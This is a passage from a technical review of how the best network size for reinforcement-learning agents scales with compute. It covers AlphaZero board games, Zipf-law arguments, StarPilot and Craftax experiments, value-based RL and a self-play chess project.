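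Other experiments show a weaker effect or none. For a problem about fluid seeping through porous material, the fitted g was zero, which means no limit on useful size. For simple children's stories, the fitted constants imply a limit of about 450 million parameters for 2.2 million distinct tokens, but the largest network tested had 29 million. The equation as a whole has better support, since it had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests on runs left out of the fit.

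If distinct examples cost money, compute alone no longer determines the best size. In an illustrative calculation with a fixed total budget, the best network has 5.2 billion parameters when data are free and 210 million when each example costs as much as an expert's label. The calculation uses assumed overfitting constants, not measured ones.

### Where the size exponent in board games may come from

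AlphaZero agents generate new games throughout training, so they do not run out of data in this way. But some positions occur far more often than others, and Neumann and Gros argue that this explains why playing strength follows a power law in network size.

The argument starts from Zipf's law, a pattern first observed in word counts. The frequency of the nth most common item is proportional to n^(−z), with z close to 1 for words. Michaud and colleagues used this law in 2023 to explain the scaling of language models. They assumed that a network learns separate tasks in order of frequency, that each task takes up the same number of parameters, and that learning a task lowers the loss by a fixed amount whenever the task comes up.

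A network with N parameters then learns a number of tasks n proportional to N. Its remaining loss is proportional to the combined frequency of all the tasks it has not learned:

(n+1)^(−z) + (n+2)^(−z) + … ≈ n^(1−z)/(z − 1)

The loss above the floor therefore falls as N^(−(z−1)), so

α_N = z − 1

If z were 1.5, α_N would be 0.5, and a network four times as large would have half the remaining loss.

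Board games produce Zipf's law almost automatically. Suppose that every turn offers b equally likely moves and that no two sequences of moves lead to the same position. After t turns there are b^t possible positions, each occurring in a fraction 1/b^t of games. With seven moves per turn, for example, each of the 49 positions possible after two turns occurs in 1/49 of games. Positions from turn t have ranks of roughly b^t, so frequency is about proportional to 1/rank and the Zipf exponent z is about 1. The frequency curve for this toy game has steps, which the rules and strategies of real games smooth out.

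Neumann and Gros found the same pattern in games played by trained agents. Frequencies followed a power law in all four games they studied, with z between 0.75 and 1.05. Openings in human chess and Go follow similar laws. Since AlphaZero learns without human games, the pattern probably comes from the rules rather than human taste.

With these values, the formula α_N = z − 1 gives a size exponent between −0.25 and 0.05. The measured size exponents for Connect Four and Pentago are 0.88 and 0.87. These exponents describe playing strength rather than loss, so they need not equal z − 1, but a value near or below zero can't explain them without a further step.

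The evidence for the rest of the argument is mixed. Agents predict common positions better than rare ones, as the theory requires. But their errors rise gradually as positions become rarer, whereas the theory implies a sharp jump between tasks the network has learned and tasks it has not. Positions are probably not separate tasks, since what an agent learns about one position helps with similar ones.

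The temperature experiments, in which agents played rated games with more or less random moves, provide a more direct test. Below a temperature of 0.5, the quality of the moves stayed constant, yet z and α_N both increased as the temperature fell, though not along the straight line that α_N = z − 1 requires. At the lowest temperatures, a few popular games accounted for 75 to 90 percent of all positions, so z describes only the small remainder. The experiments also changed the positions in the rated games but not the ones the agents had trained on, so they show that the mix of positions affects the measured α_N, but not that the mix in training produces the power law.

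Even if this account is right, a doesn't depend on α_N being well above zero. One more assumption is enough to see why, although Neumann and Gros do not take this step. Suppose that an agent has to meet a task a fixed number of times to learn it. Learning the nth task then takes an amount of data proportional to n^z. A network of size N has room for a number of tasks proportional to N, so it needs data proportional to N^z to fill that room, and compute grows as N^(1+z). This gives

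a = 1/(1 + z)

For Connect Four and Pentago, where z is roughly 0.8 to 1.0, a would be between 0.50 and 0.56. The ratio of the measured Elo exponents is 0.62 or 0.63. The two estimates are fairly close, but the theory's assumption that each task is learned either completely or not at all is the part that fits the agents' errors least well.

### Games in which larger networks play worse

Neumann and Gros found that Elo in Oware and checkers rises with the logarithm of network size up to a turning point, then falls.

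Beyond the turning point, where larger networks play worse, α_N is negative, so dividing a positive α_C by it gives a negative a. That would mean using ever smaller networks as compute budgets grow. Fitting only the rising part gives a positive α_N and a plausible ratio, but the extrapolated size eventually passes the turning point. With training settings unchanged, the best size would stop growing there. This resembles the limit for repeated data, but the cause is different because the agents never run out of new games.

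The failure also conflicts with the Zipf account. If networks learn tasks in order of frequency, a larger network should be able to do every task a smaller one can, plus some rarer ones. The largest Oware network instead got worse at common openings while improving at endings.

Neumann and Gros attribute this to the changing values of openings, and their account also explains why small networks recover. A small network can learn little besides the most common positions, which are openings. When the values of these openings change, its loss rises sharply, and training pushes it to relearn them. A large network still predicts many endings correctly, which keeps its average loss low.

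Most of the distinct positions occurred only once in training, and the evidence for this account leaves them out because their frequencies cannot be measured reliably.

If the explanation is right, the same problem may affect Oware and checkers, which Neumann and Gros also call capture-to-win games in a 2025 presentation. Before relying on a size exponent measured from small agents, a developer could check those agents' games for common endings. This check would be easy in Oware, but in checkers endings become common much more gradually, and finding where they begin to dominate would take far more games.

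## 2025–2026: optimal agent size measured directly and tested at larger budgets

Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the best network size at several compute budgets, fitted a power law to the results and checked its prediction at ten times the compute. Neither Neumann and Gros nor Hilton and colleagues had tested a predicted best size at a larger budget.

### Tuning the agents before comparing sizes

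They used StarPilot, the shooter from Hilton and colleagues' experiments, and Craftax, a game in which the agent fights enemies and advances through a series of levels. Both games generate new surroundings for each episode. The agents learned with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm whose network has one output that chooses actions (the actor) and another that estimates future reward (the critic). Training makes an action more likely if its result was better than the critic's estimate.

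Zheng and colleagues tuned the batch size and learning rate before comparing network sizes. This order matters because poor training settings had inflated the early language-model exponents. They tried seven batch sizes and seven learning rates on networks of four sizes, at budgets from 10^14 to 10^17 FLOPs. The best combination in such a grid often wins by chance, so they resampled the random seeds many times, recorded the best combination each time, and fitted power laws to all the results. The best batch size grew as C^0.39 in StarPilot and C^0.26 in Craftax, while the best learning rate hardly changed.

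Laws fitted to the smaller budgets worked well at 10^17 FLOPs. In StarPilot, the predicted settings gave an average return of 32.0, compared with 32.3 for the best combination. In Craftax, they gave 63.5, compared with 64.8.

These laws depend on the budget but not on network size, so all networks compared at one budget used the same settings. A network far from the best size might have done better with different settings.

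### Elo ratings for agents that never meet

Zheng and colleagues rated the agents through simulated contests to avoid the uneven scale of average returns. They set aside 1,024 instances of each game and had every agent play all of them. For any two agents, the one with the higher return on an instance won that contest, and a tie counted as half a win for each. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the win rates and shifted the ratings so that an agent acting at random has a rating of zero.

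These contests depend only on which of two returns is higher. A new scoring rule that preserves the order of returns therefore leaves every rating unchanged, which removes one objection to dividing one slope by another when both are measured in single-agent games. Contests decided by chance still shrink the rating differences, perhaps affecting the two slopes unequally.

Elo also extrapolated better than average return. A straight line in average return fitted the StarPilot results but poorly predicted performance at the largest budget, and in Craftax it did not fit the results at the smaller budgets.

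### The best size at each budget

Zheng and colleagues built isoFLOP profiles at six budgets from 10^15 to 10^18 FLOPs. They varied network width, kept depth fixed, and trained ten agents with different seeds at each size, for a total of 390 runs in StarPilot and 560 in Craftax. At each budget, they averaged the middle half of the ratings at each size, fitted a parabola to the averages, and took the size at its peak as optimal.

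Size here means M, the FLOPs spent on each frame. The peaks at budgets up to 10^17 FLOPs gave

M_opt ∝ C^0.44 in StarPilot and M_opt ∝ C^0.43 in Craftax

With ten times the compute, the best network is about 2.7 times as large and trains on about 3.7 times as many frames. The exponents for StarPilot and Craftax are almost equal, but the coefficients differ enough that the predicted StarPilot network is 18 times the size of the Craftax one at 10^18 FLOPs. Some difference is expected, because StarPilot agents process images while Craftax agents receive a symbolic map.

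Hilton and colleagues had estimated exponents of 0.50 to 0.65 for StarPilot. Their value for wider networks in the hard mode was 0.54, compared with 0.44 in the newer study. After a thousandfold increase in compute, that gap amounts to a twofold difference in optimal size. The two studies used different algorithms, and only the newer one did a separate training run for each budget. No experiment has shown which of these differences explains the gap.

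### Predictions at 10 and 100 times the compute

The laws in this table come from budgets up to 10^17 FLOPs.

| | StarPilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted best size at 10^18 FLOPs (FLOPs per frame) | 485 million | 27.3 million |
| Measured best size | 369 million | 26.5 million |
| Predicted best Elo at 10^18 | 1,152 | 2,043 |
| Measured best Elo | 1,111 | 2,088 |
| Elo at the predicted size | 1,103 | 2,063 |
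| Predicted Elo at 10^19 | 1,392 | 2,267 |
| Elo reached at 10^19 | 1,312 | 2,186 |

The predicted size was 31 percent too high in StarPilot and 3 percent too high in Craftax. Neither error reduced performance much. The oversized StarPilot network was 8 Elo below the best network, so it would win about 49 percent of contests between the two.

The Craftax network was 25 Elo below the best, although its size was off by only 3 percent. An error that small can't plausibly lower Elo that much, so most of the gap is probably noise. The close match in size may also be partly luck.

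At 10^19 FLOPs, Zheng and colleagues trained only the predicted size, again with ten seeds, so these runs test the predicted performance but not whether that size is optimal. The trained agents fell about 80 Elo short of the predicted rating, meaning an agent with that rating would win 61 percent of contests against them.

The Craftax run still scored 54.0 percent on the benchmark, more than double the previous published best of 20.6 percent. But it trained on 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for the earlier agent, so it is unclear how much the choice of size contributed.

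Between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOPs, agents of the predicted size gained 123 Elo in Craftax, little more than half of what the fitted line implies. In StarPilot they gained 210, close to the fitted slope. The Craftax frontier may be flattening, or the settings or size may have been wrong at the largest budget. It is hard to tell which without results from other sizes at 10^19 FLOPs.

### The parameter exponent that the formula would need

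The best Elo rose by about 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in StarPilot and by about 224 in Craftax. Dividing these slopes by 400 gives α_C, and dividing α_C by the measured a gives the α_N at which the ratio formula would be exact.

| | α_C | Measured a | Required α_N | Required Elo gain per tenfold size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 0.60 | 0.44 | 1.37 | 548 |
| Craftax | 0.56 | 0.43 | 1.30 | 521 |

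The last two columns are calculated from the published fits. Zheng and colleagues did not measure α_N or apply the formula, and every run stopped when it had used up its compute budget.

The required values of α_N are well above the 0.88 and 0.87 measured for AlphaZero agents, although the compute exponents are close to the 0.55 measured for those agents. If α_N were also 0.88 in StarPilot, the formula would give a = 0.68, and the recommended network would be three times too large after a hundredfold increase in compute.

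An experiment could settle the question by training networks of perhaps six widths on StarPilot, each until doubling the number of frames added almost nothing to its Elo. Each run would need settings and a learning-rate schedule suited to its length. The trained agents would then join the frontier agents in one league, and the slope of Elo against log M, divided by 400, would be α_N. Agents near the highest attainable score would have to be left out. For the formula to come within 0.05 of the measured exponent, the slope would have to be between about 490 and 620 Elo.

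Training would take a long time. Suppose again that inverse playing strength is the sum of a size term and a data term. With the StarPilot exponents, a frontier agent's data term is 1.27 times its size term, and reducing the data term to 5 percent of the size term takes about 20 times as many frames. The existing runs go part of the way toward that. The narrowest StarPilot network trained at 10^18 FLOPs is roughly the best size for 10^17 FLOPs, so it received about nine times its compute-optimal amount of training.

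The shape of the isoFLOP profiles provides a check that takes less compute. Under the same assumption, at a fixed budget, a network half the best size should lose 59 Elo, and one twice the best size should lose 52. If the real parabolas are much flatter or steeper, either the sum or the inferred α_N is wrong. A network 31 percent too large should lose 9 Elo, close to the 8 observed in StarPilot. But a single difference of that size is well within the noise, and the study does not report how curved the parabolas are.

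### Budgets at which the smaller network wins

In Craftax, the best network size did not always rise with compute. Zheng and colleagues compared two networks at small budgets, and the larger did better at 10^14 FLOPs, the smaller at 3 × 10^14, and the larger again at 10^15.

They suspect that a quirk of the game is the cause. On most levels, the agent must defeat at least eight enemies before it can go on to the next, but on the opening level the way down to the dungeon is open from the start. Because it lies inside a mountain and is hard to reach, agents learn to fight first. Later they learn to enter the dungeon, which earns more, and they stop fighting because it is no longer necessary.

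An agent that replaces one skill with another can reuse the same part of its network, so it does not need more capacity at that stage. The smaller network then has the advantage of seeing more frames for the same compute. The success rates fit this explanation. Up to 10^14 FLOPs, agents of both sizes rarely entered the dungeon, and at 3 × 10^14 they entered it while avoiding fights.

Zheng and colleagues compare the pattern to ray interference. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) traced this problem to the way agents generate their own training data. What an agent already does well determines what it experiences, so it can end up learning one skill at a time, with performance plateaus in between, even when learning the skills together would be better. In Craftax, the reward for the dungeon similarly crowds out the reward for fighting. However, the original account concerns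 plateaus in learning, and applying it to network size is a conjecture. Keeping the first door closed until the agent has defeated eight enemies would test this conjecture. If it is right, the larger network should then keep its lead.

The isoFLOP profiles begin at 10^15 FLOPs, so the exponent of 0.43 does not cover smaller budgets. The Craftax fits for batch size and learning rate also exclude 10^14 FLOPs. A researcher with results only from 10^14 and 3 × 10^14 FLOPs might have concluded that the optimal network size falls as the budget grows.

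The ratio formula could not have predicted the reversal either. α_C/α_N is positive as long as the best performance rises with compute and converged performance rises with size, so the formula predicts that the best size grows with compute even where it is falling. Other games may have several such transitions, and more could occur in Craftax at untested budgets. Zheng and colleagues doubt that one scaling law can hold for every reinforcement-learning environment.

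### When compute also pays for repeated updates

A2C uses each batch of experience briefly and then discards it, whereas value-based algorithms store experience and train on it repeatedly. Their central network, the Q-network, estimates the total future reward of each possible action. Temporal-difference learning trains the Q-network to match the reward just received plus the next-step estimate from a slowly updated copy of the network.

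Repeated training adds another choice. If σ is the number of updates for every new data point, compute is

C ∝ σ·N·D

A developer can use extra compute for a larger network, more data or more updates on the same data. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, studied this choice on 17 simulated movement tasks, mostly with humanoid or animal-like bodies. For four tasks they varied network size, batch size and σ together. For the other 13 they used results from earlier work, which had kept batch size fixed.

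They did not model performance at a given budget. Instead, they fixed a target return and modeled the amount of data needed to reach it:

D = D_min + (A/σ)^u + (B/N)^s

D_min is the amount of data needed no matter how large the network is or how many updates it gets. The other terms are the extra data needed because there are few updates or the network is small. On unseen combinations beyond the fitted range, the equation's predictions were off by 18 percent on average.

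For a humanoid robot learning to crawl, u = 0.15 and s = 0.75. With 17 million parameters, increasing the updates per data point from one to eight reduces the data requirement by about 20 percent. With one update per data point, increasing the parameters from 1.7 million to 17 million reduces it by about 35 percent. Either change multiplies total compute by more than six, so saving data is the only reason to make it.

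To reach the target with a given amount of data for the least compute, the two terms must balance:

u·(A/σ)^u = s·(B/N)^s

This is the familiar condition for dividing a budget between size and data, with updates in place of data. It makes N grow as σ^(u/s). The published exponents then give the following split when compute per data point, which is proportional to σN, rises tenfold:

| Task | u | s | Increase in size | Increase in updates |
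|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot, crawling | 0.15 | 0.75 | 1.5 times | 6.8 times |
| Humanoid robot, pole course | 0.27 | 0.30 | 3.0 times | 3.4 times |
| Humanoid robot, standing | 2.53 | 0.97 | 5.3 times | 1.9 times |
| Simpler humanoid, standing | 0.26 | 0.63 | 2.0 times | 5.1 times |
| Average of 7 medium tasks | 1.01 | 0.89 | 3.4 times | 2.9 times |
| Average of 6 hard tasks | 0.77 | 1.27 | 2.4 times | 4.2 times |

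The best split depends on the task, but Fu and colleagues suggest, as a starting point, enlarging the network and raising σ only mildly. Several rows of the table conflict with this advice, but direct comparisons give it some support. Putting all the extra compute into size required 11 percent more data than the recommended split, and putting it all into updates required 26 percent more. Many combinations of size and updates did almost equally well, which explains how a rough rule can work even though the exponents differ so much.

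The best size here depends on how expensive data are, as well as on the two performance exponents. If the budget covered only compute and both u and s were below 1, as they are in three of the four tasks fitted individually, a smaller network and fewer updates would always be better according to the equation. A larger network becomes worthwhile only when data are limited or expensive. Fu and colleagues therefore use a combined budget, C + δD, in which δ converts each data point into an equivalent number of FLOPs. Kaplan and colleagues had also divided compute among three quantities, but compute was their only budget.

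There is also no obvious α_N to put into the formula. The equation gives a finite data requirement for every network size, so it sets no limit on the performance a small network can reach. If such a limit exists, it may also depend on σ.

Even when searched for directly, the best size and best σ did not follow predictable trends as the combined budget grew, although total compute and total data did. Running more than 50 seeds per combination on the crawling task did not make the best size and σ predictable. Many combinations performed almost equally well, so the location of the optimum is not very informative, and missing it does little harm.

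Batch size also complicates comparisons between network sizes. In language models, network size has little effect on the largest useful batch, but Fu and colleagues found that small Q-networks did worse with large batches while large ones benefited. On the crawling task with eight updates per data point, the best batch size varied about 40-fold across network sizes.

They traced the problem to the training targets. A small network reuses the same features for many situations, so an update that improves one estimate can worsen others, including those used as the next targets. To test this, they trained a second, passive network on the main network's targets. When the main network was small, the passive one predicted new data poorly, regardless of its own size. Using the same large batch for every size could therefore overstate the benefit of size, because large batches suit small networks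 poorly.

### A larger chess network that did not pull ahead

The newest AlphaZero-style evidence comes from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026), a much smaller project than DeepMind's. Braun trained a chess program from random weights for 2.5 days on one machine with eight graphics cards. The run started with a network of 12 residual blocks and 128 channels, then switched to one with 14 blocks and 160 channels, which has 6.32 million parameters. The final version of the program reached a rating of about 3,250 with 100,000 search simulations per move.

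Braun then tried a network with 19 blocks and 176 channels. It initially made the same predictions as the 6.32-million-parameter network, so it did not have to relearn chess. With the training available, it only matched the smaller network.

That would be expected whether or not the smaller network was the best size. The larger network does only about 1.6 times as much arithmetic per position in its main layers. Under the Connect Four exponents and a formula that adds size and data terms, a network 1.6 times too large loses about 30 Elo at a fixed budget, and one 1.6 times too small loses about 25. The program's final 100-game matches had error margins of about 50 Elo, larger than either loss.

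The result is weak evidence against the smaller network having been far too small. If it had been, the larger network should eventually have become about 75 Elo stronger, based on the Connect Four exponent. But the larger network may have needed more time, and copying the smaller network's predictions may have limited its improvement. The smaller network was improving very slowly by then. Braun concludes that choosing between the two requires comparing them at matched compute, and suggests testing other changes, including more search during self-play and fresher training data.

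Estimating an exponent requires the best size at two or more budgets, so one case at one budget isn't enough. The formula also assumes a single network size for the whole run and doesn't cover runs that change networks partway through.

An earlier version of the project's system replaced its network whenever a larger candidate had a low enough training loss. It once switched to a candidate about 270 Elo weaker, whose loss was low only because it had trained more on the same positions. The system now switches based on matches between the networks, in line with the earlier finding that loss is a poor guide to AlphaZero's playing strength.

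FLOPs also predicted speed poorly. In a test of 12-block networks, one with 120 channels did 12 percent less arithmetic per position than one with 128, but processed 10 percent fewer positions per second. The best size for a budget in FLOPs, whether found by search or by formula, may therefore not be the best for a budget in hours or dollars.

### Direct search and the ratio formula compared

In the StarPilot experiments, the runs used to fit the size law, at budgets up to 10^17 FLOPs, took about 10^19 FLOPs in total, as much as training a single agent at the experiments' largest budget. These runs provided α_C, but Zheng and colleagues would have needed α_N as well to use the formula. Measuring α_N by training the best network for each of the five fitted budgets 20 times longer, with ten seeds, would take about 2.9 × 10^19 FLOPs, nearly three times as much as the original runs.

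The formula permits a coarser search, but testing three sizes per budget instead of four to eight would use only about 6 × 10^18 fewer FLOPs, far too little to make up the difference. Tuning the batch size and learning rate, which both methods need, took more compute than either, around 1.4 × 10^20 FLOPs if every combination ran with five seeds.

Applying the formula to the AlphaZero agents neither added nor saved compute, because Neumann and Gros took all their data from the same runs. The formula would save compute only if someone had already trained converged agents for another purpose.

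Direct search also makes fewer assumptions than the formula. Both assume that the settings treat all sizes fairly and that the power law continues beyond the fitted budgets. The formula also assumes that the exponent for converged performance is steady, that the constant-fraction condition holds, and that performance is measured on a scale where both performance curves are power laws. For direct search, the scale only has to rank performance correctly.

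Searching for the optimal size also produces errors, notably when the range of sizes tested drifts away from the optimum as budgets grow. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated this drift with noise-free language-model loss curves. In the worst case, the recommended amount of data was about 35 percent too high after a thousandfold extrapolation. For Meta's published Llama 3 results, the parabola method recommended about 60 percent more data than a fit to the whole loss surface, an error equivalent to wasting 6.5 percent of the largest model's compute.

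This problem looks small in the agent experiments. If the FLOPs per frame grow as the square of the width, the middle of each range of sizes that Zheng and colleagues tested was within about 20 percent of the size given by their law. But their ranges were narrow, which makes a parabola more sensitive to being off-center.

The formula depends on two slopes, and a 14 percent error in either one changes the StarPilot exponent by about 0.06. That is enough to produce a size error as large as the 31 percent error from direct search at 10^18 FLOPs. Between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOPs, the slope of performance was 13 percent below its fitted value for StarPilot and 45 percent below it for Craftax. With the required α_N of 1.30, the lower Craftax slope would reduce the computed exponent from 0.43 to 0.24.

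Fitting one surface to all the runs might avoid both the parabolas and the long training. Czech and colleagues recommend this for language models. They simplify the fit by searching only over the two exponents and solving for the other constants with linear algebra. Replacing loss with inverse playing strength would extend the method to agents and give an estimate of α_N from runs that had not converged. The estimate would be reliable only if the sum of a size term and a data term describes the agents well, which could be tested on Zheng and colleagues' 950 runs.
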